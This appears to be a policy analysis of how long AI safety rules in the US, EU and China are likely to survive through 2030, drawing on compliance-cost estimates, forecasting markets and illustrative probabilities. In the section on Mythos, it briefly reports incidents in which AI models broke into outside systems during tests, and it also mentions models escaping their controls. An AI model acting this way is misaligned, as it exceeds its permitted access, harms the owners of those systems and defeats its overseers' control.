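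| Sarbanes-Oxley, internal controls (2002) | Their own assessment of financial controls, with an outside audit | Audit exemptions for small companies in 2010 and new ones in 2012 | No major change |
| Dodd-Frank, payments to governments (2010) | What oil and mining companies pay foreign and US governments | A court struck down the SEC's first rule in 2013; Congress overturned the second in 2017 | No major change; a milder rule followed in 2020 |
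| Corporate Transparency Act (2021) | The real owners of most small companies | The Treasury exempted all domestic companies in March 2025 | No major change |

The EU's sustainability reporting rules, which lost most of their scope in 2026, also count as a failure. All of these laws mainly required disclosure, so a light burden is not enough to protect a law. The Corporate Transparency Act applied to more than 30 million companies, and the public could not see the data they filed, so the law had many reluctant filers and few users to defend it. The statute remains law, but the Treasury exempted almost all of those companies without a vote in Congress.

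Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil studied transparency policies in several industries for *Full Disclosure* (2007). They concluded that these policies tend to decay unless organized users defend and improve them, because a few companies bear the cost of disclosure while the benefits are spread thinly across the public.

SB 53 looks less promising by that standard than the Toxics Release Inventory. Neighbors can compare how many tons of benzene two factories release, but AI safety frameworks are long documents that define terms differently, and few people read them and nobody can rank them with confidence. Most of the numbers that might interest the public, such as how often a model escaped its controls, are reported privately to a state office.

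### Formal and practical durability

The claim that light laws last longer holds in a limited way for formal durability. The three states show no sign of repealing their frontier laws, and the largest developers have little reason to ask them to. New York and Illinois also charge developers for the cost of administering the laws, which protects the laws from budget cuts. In Illinois each large developer pays a proportional share, so a hostile legislature could not defund the program just by leaving it out of the budget. These protections don't stop Congress from displacing a light law as easily as a strict one, or the states from going further themselves.

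The claim that light laws last longer is much weaker when it comes to practical durability. SB 1047 would have let a state agency revise the definition of a covered model every year from 2027. SB 53, the lighter law, leaves that to the legislature, so it is more likely to fall behind the technology. A light law also lets companies decide how much they have to do. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights quotes a typical promise that no auditor could test: "we may also solicit external expert input".

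The Illinois audits could repair this weakness or worsen it. From 2028 they will create a group of professionals who are paid to read the frameworks and would lose business if the law disappeared, much as accountants would if Congress ended the Sarbanes-Oxley audits. The auditors must report on the developer's compliance and internal controls, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). But fines of up to $3 million for breaking its own framework also give a company a new reason to promise less. If frameworks become shorter and vaguer during 2027, companies will be preparing for the audits by lowering the standard they must meet, without any change to the statute.

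## Does international competition wear down AI safety rules?

Governments may also weaken their rules because they fear falling behind a rival country. Officials believe that a safety rule slows their developers down, so they cut it or never pass it. The rival's officials then see their developers at a disadvantage and cut their rules too, which gives the first government a reason to cut again. Both countries end up with weaker rules than either would have chosen if it had trusted the other to keep its own.

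Economists have modeled parts of this process, mostly for companies, and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarizes the main results. Stuart Armstrong and colleagues showed in 2016 that developers have less reason to be careful as the value of arriving first grows. In a 2026 model by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. They race indefinitely if the risk is low but not if it is high, and holding back is harder when they can hide their capabilities from each other.

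In an experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants based their choices partly on what their opponent had just done, and those who were behind chose unsafe development more often. The participants were volunteers playing a game, so the result may not apply to governments, but it fits the way politicians talk about falling behind.

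Rules erode like this only if compliance is expensive or officials believe it is. Developers must also be able to escape a rule by moving, and rival governments must not impose similar rules on their own developers.

Moving does little to help developers escape frontier AI rules. The EU AI Act applies to any model on the EU market, wherever it was built, so a company that leaves Europe escapes the Act only if it also gives up its European customers. Companies can still hold back a product, as Meta did in 2024 when it kept some of its Llama models out of the EU. They can also stay and follow the letter of the law while avoiding as much of its substance as possible, which *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) calls "avoision".

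American developers' main rivals are also regulated. Many Chinese chatbots must pass a security assessment before launch, which no American state requires. But China does not require developers to test models for catastrophic risk, so the fear of being the only country with a rule is more reasonable for that kind of testing.

### What compliance costs a frontier developer

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost of meeting the strictest duties then under negotiation for general-purpose models, which came from a European Parliament draft that did not become law. The group, which wanted strict rules, assumed that a developer would need five extra staff for at least three months, paid San Francisco salaries, as well as outside evaluations and €360,000 for documentation and quality management.

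| Training operations | Total investment | Compliance cost | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | €61 million | About €0.8 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 | €234 million | About €1 million | 0.42% |
| 2 × 10^25 (GPT-4) | €457 million | About €1 million | 0.22% |
| 10^26 | €2 billion | About €1.4 million | 0.07% |

The shares look small partly because the group counted the full price of the chips, which a company can reuse for later models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train. The same compliance bill would be about 1% of $100 million. The estimate also left out safety work that companies already did and the cost of fixing any problems the evaluations found.

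Training has become much more expensive since then. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) estimates that the training programs for this year's frontier models cost hundreds of millions of dollars and cites projections of $1 billion to $3 billion per model for late 2027. Even if compliance cost ten times the highest figure in the table, it would be about 3% of a $500 million program.

Critics of regulation have not produced much larger figures for frontier developers. For *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, Rinehart (2025) asked several AI models to read the June 2025 version of the RAISE Act and estimate the hours of work it would require. Their estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year. At $200 an hour, a high rate, the largest estimate comes to about $560,000. AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US* applied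 the same method to a proposed federal reporting rule. The official estimate was 333 hours, and the AI models' estimates ranged from 280 to 1,140. Such estimates are weak evidence, and Rinehart treats their spread as a sign of how unpredictable the costs are. But they would have to be too low by a factor of ten or more for the costs to matter much to a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on training.

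Estimates for the AI Act as a whole are higher. *Red Teaming AI Policy* cites costs of up to €400,000 for some systems and models, and up to 17% on top of development costs. A €400,000 bill is 17% of a project that costs about €2.4 million. Costs on that scale are a serious burden for a small company building a hiring tool, but the percentages are a poor guide to costs for frontier models. Costs may also fall. The Institute for Law & AI's *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* predicts that AI systems will run evaluations, compile transparency reports and monitor for incidents.

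These estimates include staff time and fees but not sales lost to delay. A developer can write a safety framework while it trains a model, but it loses sales if a rule holds back a finished model. If a new model would earn an extra $200 million a month, a 30-day review would cost the developer over 100 times the highest compliance cost in the table. Developers therefore have far more reason to oppose a rule that delays a release than one that requires a report.

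### The race argument in Washington

American politicians of both parties have argued that the country must stay ahead of China in AI. The AI Now Institute, which wants tighter control of the industry, traces this argument to the end of the Biden administration. In October 2024 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, called for government investment in AI to strengthen the country's position against China. Trump went further and argued that regulation itself could cause the United States to lose the AI race.

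Companies make the same case. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Google as saying that AI policy has "paid disproportionate attention to the risks" and that policy decisions will determine the outcome of a global competition. The paper uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the underlying belief that a country must give up safety oversight to keep its speed. It disputes that oversight slows developers much.

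It is hard to tell how often the argument about international competition changed a decision. Trump's January 2025 order on AI promised to remove barriers to American innovation, but he would probably have revoked Biden's order even without a Chinese rival, because the Republican platform had already attacked it as left-wing. During the fight over California's SB 1047, eight Democratic members of Congress wrote to Governor Newsom that they feared for "the innovation economy of California", but they were not mainly worried about losing business to another country. When House Republicans tried to stop the states from regulating AI, warnings about China did not win them a majority even in a Republican Senate.

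The clearest case, though a smaller one, is the June 2026 order. Trump delayed it because he was worried about America's technological edge, then signed a milder version.

### American threats against European rules

Trade pressure differs from competition because a government may give in just to avoid tariffs, even if it doesn't think its rules are costly. The main American tool is Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the president retaliate against foreign practices that his administration finds unfair. Section 301 became more important after the Supreme Court struck down most of Trump's 2025 tariffs, which rested on a different law.

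In September 2025, a day after the European Commission fined Google $3.5 billion, Trump threatened the EU with a Section 301 case (Fortnam 2025, *Trump threatens EU with Section 301 case over Google, Apple fines*). The US Trade Representative's office later raised the prospect of fees or restrictions on European services and named companies that benefit from access to the American market. *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax* (Accounting Today) lists SAP and Mistral among them. Mistral is Europe's best-known frontier developer, so the threatened measures could hurt the company that European leaders most want to succeed.

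US pressure on EU tech rules continued through 2026. In April the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, said his government was discussing the Digital Markets Act with the Commission "really for the first time ever" (quoted in ITIF, *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies*, 2026). That act sets competition rules for the largest online platforms. In July US lawmakers asked Trump to investigate both it and the Digital Services Act (Stanciuc, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*, 2026). Days later the Commission fined Google another €890 million, and Trump said he would "immediately initiate" an investigation (Hallam, *Trump threatens EU with tariff probe over Google, tech fines*, 2026). In October the US government warned that it would not lower its tariffs on European steel unless the EU softened its enforcement of the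 Digital Markets Act, according to a Politico report quoted by Penfrat (2026).

None of these threats was aimed at the AI Act. The Section 301 findings that USTR (2026) published in November cover 14 economies and concern excess manufacturing capacity, not digital rules. The Digital Omnibus kept the duties that fall mostly on American companies, so its content does not suggest that American pressure shaped it.

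The threats may even make concessions harder. In 2025 the AI Now Institute observed that European officials were holding back from rewriting their digital laws for fear of appearing to give in to Washington. In late November 2026 several EU leaders were open to a tax on digital companies despite the risk of a clash with Trump, according to Raw Story's *'Tide is turning'* (2026), which summarizes a Politico report.

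The AI Act could still become a target if the Commission fines OpenAI or Anthropic. The October warning was about enforcement, where a concession would be hard to detect.

### Europe's own fear of falling behind

Competition has had more effect in Europe through the EU's own worries about its economy. In February 2025 the Commission withdrew the proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for people harmed by AI systems to win compensation, saying it saw no prospect of agreement among legislators. Nine months later, after European companies had lobbied for a delay, it proposed the Omnibus.

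Both decisions are consistent with competition weakening the rules, but they don't prove it, because there were other reasons for each. The liability proposal had little support in the Council, and the missing technical standards were a good reason to postpone the high-risk rules. Competition probably does more to explain why officials looked for rules to cut than which ones they chose.

### What Mythos and the break-ins changed

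Washington turned toward testing AI models in 2026, which suggests that competition does not always loosen safety rules. According to Bullock, until April the administration had dismissed national security worries about AI and dealt with safety mainly by trying to override state laws. Then Anthropic announced its Mythos model. Within two months, senior officials were considering mandatory approval before release, like the Food and Drug Administration's approval of medicines, and Trump had ordered a voluntary testing program.

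Industry adjusted too. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a blueprint for federal rules that a leading developer published the day after Trump's order. The blueprint would write the duties in the California, New York and Illinois measures into federal law before preempting the states, and would strengthen CAISI. Like others in 2025, the company wanted to remove state laws, but it no longer asked for preemption without federal rules to replace them.

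The summer's incidents, in which models from OpenAI and several other companies broke into outside systems during tests, pushed further in the same direction. The Accord, the December bills in Congress, the Commission's talk of recalls and the reporting channel between Washington and Beijing all followed. The incidents were probably not the only cause, since the midterm campaign was also under way.

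This turn fits the Fudenberg and Koh model, in which racing stops making sense once the shared danger is high enough. It also shows that rivalry can lead governments to add rules as well as remove them. A government that fears China has reasons to test models for hacking ability and to stop foreigners from obtaining them, as Washington did with Anthropic's Fable 5 in June.

The change has limits. The federal measures adopted since April are voluntary or are based on export law, and Congress has passed no legislation on the issue. Officials could lose interest if a year passed without an incident, or if a Chinese model took the lead.

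### What voters want

American voters give politicians little reason to cut AI rules. In a May 2025 national survey of likely voters, more than 70% wanted state and federal regulators to have a role in AI policy, according to Sanders and Schneier (2026) in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*. They also cite a December 2025 Navigator Research poll in which supporters of more AI regulation outnumbered opponents by 48 percentage points.

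General support for regulation doesn't show what voters would give up for it. In the spring of 2025, Gallup asked more than 3,000 American adults whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, or develop AI as fast as possible even if that meant fewer rules. About 80% chose the rules and 9% chose speed. The question did not mention China, and some of the 80% might have answered differently if warned that China would win. All three polls predate Mythos.

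Public opinion has influenced policy less than these margins suggest. Sanders and Schneier argued in March that AI could become a dividing line in the midterms, but few people seem to have based their votes on it.

### Which rules competition has moved

The table sorts the main cases by what each rule controls. The last column is a judgement.

| Rule | What it controls | What happened | Role of competition |
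|---|---|---|---|
| US government review of new models (2026) | Speed of release | Cut from 90 days to 30 before signing; voluntary | Strong |
| SB 1047's ban on unsafe releases (2024) | Market entry | Vetoed | Some, mostly fear for California's own industry |
| EU high-risk rules | Market entry | Postponed by 12 to 16 months | Some, alongside missing standards |
| China's security assessment for generative AI (2023) | Market entry | Narrowed before it took effect | Probably some, given the priority on growth |
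| Biden's reporting duty for frontier developers | Reporting | Ended in January 2025 | Some, alongside party politics |
| State frontier laws | Mostly reporting | In force or due to start; each later law has a shorter deadline than California's | Little |
| EU duties on general-purpose models | Reporting and risk reduction | Almost unchanged | Little so far |

Competition has mostly affected rules that delay a release or decide whether a product may enter the market, usually before they took effect. Reporting duties have held up better, as one would expect from the cost estimates. CSIS found incident reporting in many of the American and international frameworks it compared, though the deadlines differ.

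Biden's reporting duty is the main exception. It would have cost developers little, but it rested on an executive order, which Trump revoked.

When one government has loosened its AI rules, others have not always followed. After Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, the EU did start to loosen its rules, but three American states passed frontier AI laws and China kept adding rules of its own. The states may have acted partly because the federal government had withdrawn.

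Reporting could also make the race less dangerous, because governments and companies find it harder to hold back when they can only guess what a rival has built. The existing reporting duties do little to reduce that uncertainty, because incident reports are confidential and the authorities that receive them are not required to share them abroad. The new channel between Washington and Beijing comes closer, but it covers only incidents and does not cover capabilities.

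## Which commitments are likely to be in force in 2030?

Reporting duties have held up better against competition than rules that can delay a release, but the record covers only a few years. By the end of 2030, the United States will have a new president, the European Union a new Parliament, and China a new legislature. Few published forecasts extend that far, and most cover only whether the US Congress will act within a few months.

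### Forecasts that events have tested

On prediction markets such as Kalshi and Polymarket, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 13 cents implies a chance of about 13%. Manifold works the same way, mostly with play money. Metaculus, Good Judgment Open and the RAND Forecasting Initiative combine estimates from volunteers.

Forecasters have been right about Congress mainly by predicting that it would not act. Participants in the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates* AI put the chance of such a law before 2026 at 1%. Kalshi's traders put the chance of a similar law at 6% near their market's close, according to Quiver Quantitative. No such law passed. Orrery's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill in 2025?* records that Polymarket's version also resolved "no", as did Manifold's *Federal AI preemption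 provision passes by July 14, 2025?*, on the House's ten-year moratorium.

Analysts reached the same view. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) thought in late 2025 that a moratorium was unlikely to get into the defense bill. In March 2026 a lawyer told CFO Dive that the outlook for a comprehensive federal law that year was "very bleak". In April, Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Playbook Tests Congress' Appetite for Bipartisan Action* (2026) described "long odds".

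*The Next Three Phases of AI Politics* (Leicht, 2026) predicted at the start of the year that Congress would be deadlocked until the midterms, because Democrats could expect better terms in the next Congress. A short window for legislation would then open, and would close around late 2027, when candidates began campaigning for the presidential primaries. The deadlock came as predicted, and by mid-September 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Leicht expected the window to close partly because a few defectors can sink a bill when majorities are thin. The Democrats' House majority will not be thin, so the window may stay open longer than Leicht thought.

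Forecasters have been wrong about the courts. In February 2026, participants in Good Judgment Open's *Before 10 October 2026, will a California state or US federal court* (2025) gave a 72% chance that a court would block some part of SB 53 or declare it unlawful, up 13 points in a month. Such a ruling required someone to sue and win at least temporary relief within about eight months. No ruling of this kind is known, and nobody appears to have sued.

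The State of AI Report, a yearly review of the industry, also overestimated how quickly litigation would move. It predicted that Trump would issue an order against state AI laws and that the Supreme Court would strike it down within a year. Trump issued the order, but the Court did not strike it down in that time, and State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) counts the prediction as partly right. The report's team grades its own predictions, and since 2018 it has recorded 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Another partial hit was a 2024 forecast that early implementation of the EU AI Act would be softer than expected. The Commission proposed the Omnibus only weeks after the forecast's one-year period ended.

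Two other forecasts were right but are weaker evidence than they seem. Good Judgment Open's question on New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act stood at 59% before Governor Hochul signed the act in December 2025, but the figure had jumped 28 points in a day, probably on news of her plans. On Metaculus, *Will the EU AI Act implement regulations on foundation models?* (RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison, 2023) reached a final forecast of 99%, but the EU had finished the law by then.

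### Forecasts that are still open

Several forecasting questions close within weeks, and all look likely to resolve "no". In July, Metaculus' *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* showed a 21% chance of either by the end of December, based on forecasts from 820 people. Trump's June order does not count, because a qualifying statute or order must impose a new safety requirement on a private company, according to Manifold's *[ACX 2026] Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute*, which copies the Metaculus wording and stood at 37% in January.

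Traders also became less confident during the year that a federal law would pass. A Kalshi market, copied on Solflare's *Will AI regulation become law in 2026?*, stood at 32% in March. By 30 May, a very similar Polymarket market stood at 13% (Miller, 2026, *Understanding the Low Odds of a Federal AI Safety Bill by 2027*). Both markets concern laws that forbid certain models, limit training or restrict uses, so a federal copy of SB 53, which would only require disclosure, might not have counted.

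Manifold's market *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027?* also fell, from 38% in November 2025 to 24% by March 2026. A law that preempted only some kinds of AI regulation would count.

Only two questions reach well past 2026, and hardly anyone has traded on them. Manifold's *Will federal legislation pre-empt CA SB 53 by Nov 2028?* stood at 50% in April with one trader, so the figure carries almost no information. Manifold's question on whether a federal moratorium on nearly all state AI regulation will be in place before 2030 stood at 34% in December 2025, with five traders. A moratorium counts only if it covers most state AI laws, including those on catastrophic risk, or makes more than $10 billion of federal money conditional on states not having such laws.

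Busier markets also deserve some caution. A study of more than 2,500 political markets found that Kalshi's were right 78% of the time on the eve of election night, according to Axios' *Kalshi launches an "S&P 500 for politics"* (2026). Struct's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?* shows that Polymarket's question on an AI safety law had attracted only 597 traders and about $96,000.

After the midterms, Hashim made the most specific prediction of any named analyst. He expected Congress to pass a bill stronger than FRONTIER in the first few months of 2027, one that would require approval of the most powerful models and have narrower preemption. He thought Trump might sign it because AI companies, preparing for a possible Democratic president, would tone down their opposition. Hashim looks more likely to be right about the bill's content than its timing. The December bills go beyond FRONTIER's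 July version, but sponsors must reintroduce them in January and still need some Republican votes and Trump's signature.

In a panel discussion, *Assessing the Impact of the Midterm Elections on US Tech Policy* (Hendrix, 2026), Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen said the appetite for regulation after ChatGPT's release lasted about six months. He saw a new opening but called its direction "very much up for grabs".

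No platform appears to have asked whether the EU will delay the AI Act again. The nearest question, Manifold's *Will the EU AI Act lead to an enforcement action* against a frontier lab in 2026, stood at 63% in May. A formal request for information counts as enforcement under its rules, so the AI Office's letters in August probably resolved it as yes. For China, the RAND Forecasting Initiative asked *Will China implement new national-level measures that regulate AI development* (2025), covering May to December 2025, but suspended the question. The answer would probably have been yes, since the labeling measures took effect that September. The law firm Bird & Bird wrote in 2025 that the final version of a unified Chinese AI law might take years, and there is still no final version.

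| Forecast | Date | What had to happen | Chance | Outcome by 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND Forecasting Initiative | End of 2025 | Federal law that substantively regulates AI, before 2026 | 1% | Did not happen |
| Good Judgment Open | Late 2025 | RAISE Act becomes law before 7 February 2026 | 59% | Happened |
| Good Judgment Open | February 2026 | Court relief against any part of SB 53 before 10 October 2026 | 72% | No ruling known |
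| Manifold | March 2026 | Federal law preempting some state AI regulation by 3 January 2027 | 24% | No law yet |
| Solflare, copying Kalshi | March 2026 | Federal law restricting AI models or their use by 1 January 2027 | 32% | No qualifying law known |
| Miller, on Polymarket | May 2026 | Much the same, by 31 December 2026 | 13% | No qualifying law known |
| Manifold | May 2026 | Formal AI Act enforcement step against a frontier lab in 2026 | 63% | Probably happened |
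| Metaculus | July 2026 | New federal safety requirement on AI companies in 2026 | 21% | None known |
| Manifold | December 2025 | Moratorium on most state AI laws before 2030 | 34% | Open |
| Manifold | April 2026 | Federal statute preempts major parts of SB 53 by November 2028 | 50% | Open |
| Hashim | November 2026 | Federal law stronger than FRONTIER in early 2027 | Expected, no number | Open |
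| Bird & Bird | 2025 | Unified Chinese AI law takes years | "May", no number | Holding |

### From yearly risk to a chance of survival

Nobody has published forecasts for most of the rules, so an estimate for 2030 has to start from assumptions. If a rule has a 5% chance of repeal each year, its chance of surviving the four years from January 2027 to the end of 2030 is 0.95 to the fourth power, or about 81%. The chance of survival is 92% if the yearly risk is 2%, and 66% if it is 10%. These figures are illustrative, as are all the probabilities that follow.

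Political risk varies from year to year. A contested presidential order might face a 5% risk in each of 2027 and 2028, 40% in 2029 under a new president, and 10% in 2030. Most of the risk would fall in 2029, and the order's chance of lasting through 2030 would be 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.60 × 0.90, or about 49%.

The main threat to SB 53 is a federal statute that preempts its duties and replaces them with weaker ones. There might be a 30% chance that Congress passes a preempting statute by the end of 2030. Trump wants a single standard, but Democrats are about to control both houses, and their leading bills leave stronger state laws alone. If Congress does pass one, the chance that it covers SB 53's duties might be 80%, because frontier laws have been the main target of preemption so far. The chance that the federal duties would then be weaker than California's might be 30%, because CSIS sees an emerging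 consensus on published safety frameworks and the FRONTIER Act would have made most of SB 53's duties stricter.

| Step | Illustrative chance | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Congress passes a statute that preempts some state AI laws | 30% | 30% |
| The statute covers SB 53's duties | 80% | 24% |
| The federal duties are weaker | 30% | 7% |

On these numbers, California would lose control of its rules about a quarter of the time, but developers would end up with lighter duties only about 7% of the time. The 7% figure leaves out laws the states would no longer be able to pass.

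If there were also a 1% chance each year that California weakened SB 53, and a 10% chance over the whole period that the courts struck down its framework duty, the duty would have about a 66% chance of lasting (0.76 × 0.96 × 0.90). Using Manifold's 50% instead of 30% in the first step would lower that to about 52%. The estimate depends more on what Congress does than on anything in California.

Whether a preempting law is still in force in 2030 also depends on when it passes. A three-year ban like the one in the June draft would expire in early 2030 if Congress passed it in early 2027. SB 53 would come back into force that year unless Congress extended the ban.

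One federal statute would probably override all three state laws, so their chances of lasting are linked. Under the assumptions that give each law a 66% chance of lasting, the chance that all three last is nearly half, compared with less than 30% if their outcomes were independent.

### The calendar of risk

| Date | What happens | Rules most exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 January 2027 | New York's duties and the first Illinois duties begin; the new Congress takes office | State frontier laws |
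| Late 2027 | Presidential primary campaigns begin | Federal bills of every kind |
| 2 December 2027 | EU high-risk duties begin for the uses in Annex III | The high-risk duties |
| 1 January 2028 | Illinois frameworks and audits begin | The audits |
| March 2028 | A new National People's Congress takes office, with a five-year legislative plan probably following in September | China's interim measures, if the plan includes an AI law |
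| 2 August 2028 | EU high-risk duties begin for regulated products | The high-risk duties |
| 7 November 2028 | Americans elect a president, who takes office on 20 January 2029 | Executive orders and the Accord |
| June 2029 | Europeans elect a new Parliament; the Commission's review of the AI Act is due by 2 August | GPAI duties |

The state laws are probably most at risk in 2027. If Leicht is right, Congress is most likely to pass a federal AI law that year, and any such law will need votes from Republicans who may ask for preemption in return. A failed attempt would help the state laws, because the New York and Illinois duties would be in operation before Congress had another good chance.

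In Europe, the risk is that rules will be postponed before they take effect. National governments are again behind schedule. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* found that several had still not appointed authorities to supervise certain AI systems. That would give the Commission a practical reason to propose another delay, but it would have to do so early in 2027. After the December 2027 start date, postponement will be harder to justify because companies will have paid to comply.

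The 2029 review is less of a threat to the GPAI duties than its timing suggests, because the new Commission will probably not take office until late that year. Even if it proposed cuts in early 2030, they would take effect by December 2030 only if the Parliament and the Council agreed within months.

### Eleven commitments, ranked

The percentages below are judgements, not published forecasts, and most could be wrong by 10 or 15 points. A duty counts as surviving if the same government still imposes it on 31 December 2030, at least as strictly as it does now. A document or promise named in a row counts as surviving if it still holds on that date.

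| Commitment | Chance of survival | Likeliest way it would end | Event that would change the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| China: generative AI providers answer for content and pass security assessments | 95% | A new AI law or State Council regulation loosens them | An official draft that exempts some public services |
| EU: GPAI duties, including those for systemic risk | 90% | An amendment that grows out of the wider review of digital law | A Commission proposal to reopen the chapter |
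| EU: high-risk duties for the uses in Annex III | 75% | Exemptions for one industry after another | A second Omnibus, or publication of the missing standards |
| United States: some federal testing of frontier models before release | 75% | A new administration loses interest and companies stop cooperating | A statute that gives a federal office the power to test |
| California and New York: incident reporting | 70% | Federal preemption | A federal frontier law signed without preemption |
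| California and New York: published safety frameworks | 65% | Federal preemption, or a First Amendment ruling | An appeals court ruling on a similar disclosure law |
| Illinois: yearly outside audits | 55% | Federal preemption, or a delay before January 2028 | Accepted audit standards, or a lawsuit by a trade group |
| China: licenses for exporting the largest models (still a draft) | 45% | Suspension as part of a trade deal with Washington | The final text of the catalogue |
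| United States: the June 2026 order on frontier models | 40% | Revocation by the next president | Publication of the framework, or a statute that replaces it |
| EU: the GPAI Code of Practice as the main way to show compliance | 30% | A harmonised standard replaces it | A timetable for that standard |
| White House Accord: all six companies keep an outside auditor and a board committee | 20% | Companies drop or shrink the arrangements without saying so | Completed audits, or a law that requires them |

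China's content duties are the most likely to be in force in 2030, because they serve an aim that Chinese regulators have not given up, even when relaxing other parts of the same rules. The text of the Interim Measures is much less likely to survive, since a unified law or a State Council regulation could absorb it. If the next legislative plan gave priority to an AI law, that change would probably come after 2030.

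The EU's duties on general-purpose AI (GPAI) are almost as likely to be law in 2030. That estimate is little guide to enforcement, and there is perhaps a one in two chance that the Commission will have fined a frontier developer for breaking them by the end of that year.

The EU's high-risk duties are more likely than the US state laws to be in force in 2030, even though they have been delayed once. If they were delayed by another year, the Annex III duties would still begin in December 2028. The estimate is no higher than 75% because the EU could exempt important uses, as it has already done for some AI in machinery.

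Federal testing can outlast the executive order behind it. The Commerce Department's testing agreements survived the revocation of Biden's order, and both parties now have reasons to want early access to powerful models. Trump's June order is much more vulnerable to revocation than most executive orders, because successive administrations now disagree on AI policy. A federal statute could also make the order unnecessary.

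Among the state duties, the outside audits face the most obstacles. They are the only duties trade groups have called impossible to meet, and they won't begin until 2028. If auditors have clients and a settled method by the end of that year, the estimate for the audits should rise to about 65%, with most of the remaining risk coming from Congress. New York may tighten its framework duty before 2028, which would count as survival.

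The Accord ranks last because it depends on six companies keeping their promises for four years. If each had an 80% chance of doing so, independently of the others, there would be a 26% chance that all six did. Companies tend to copy each other, which raises that figure, but the change of president lowers it.

A federal frontier law would change more of these estimates than any other event. If it did not preempt state law, the estimate for the state frameworks would rise to about 85%, some federal testing would be almost certain, and the Accord would become largely redundant. If it indefinitely barred states from regulating the same subjects, the estimates in the three state rows would fall close to zero on the day the president signed it, even if the federal duties were stricter.
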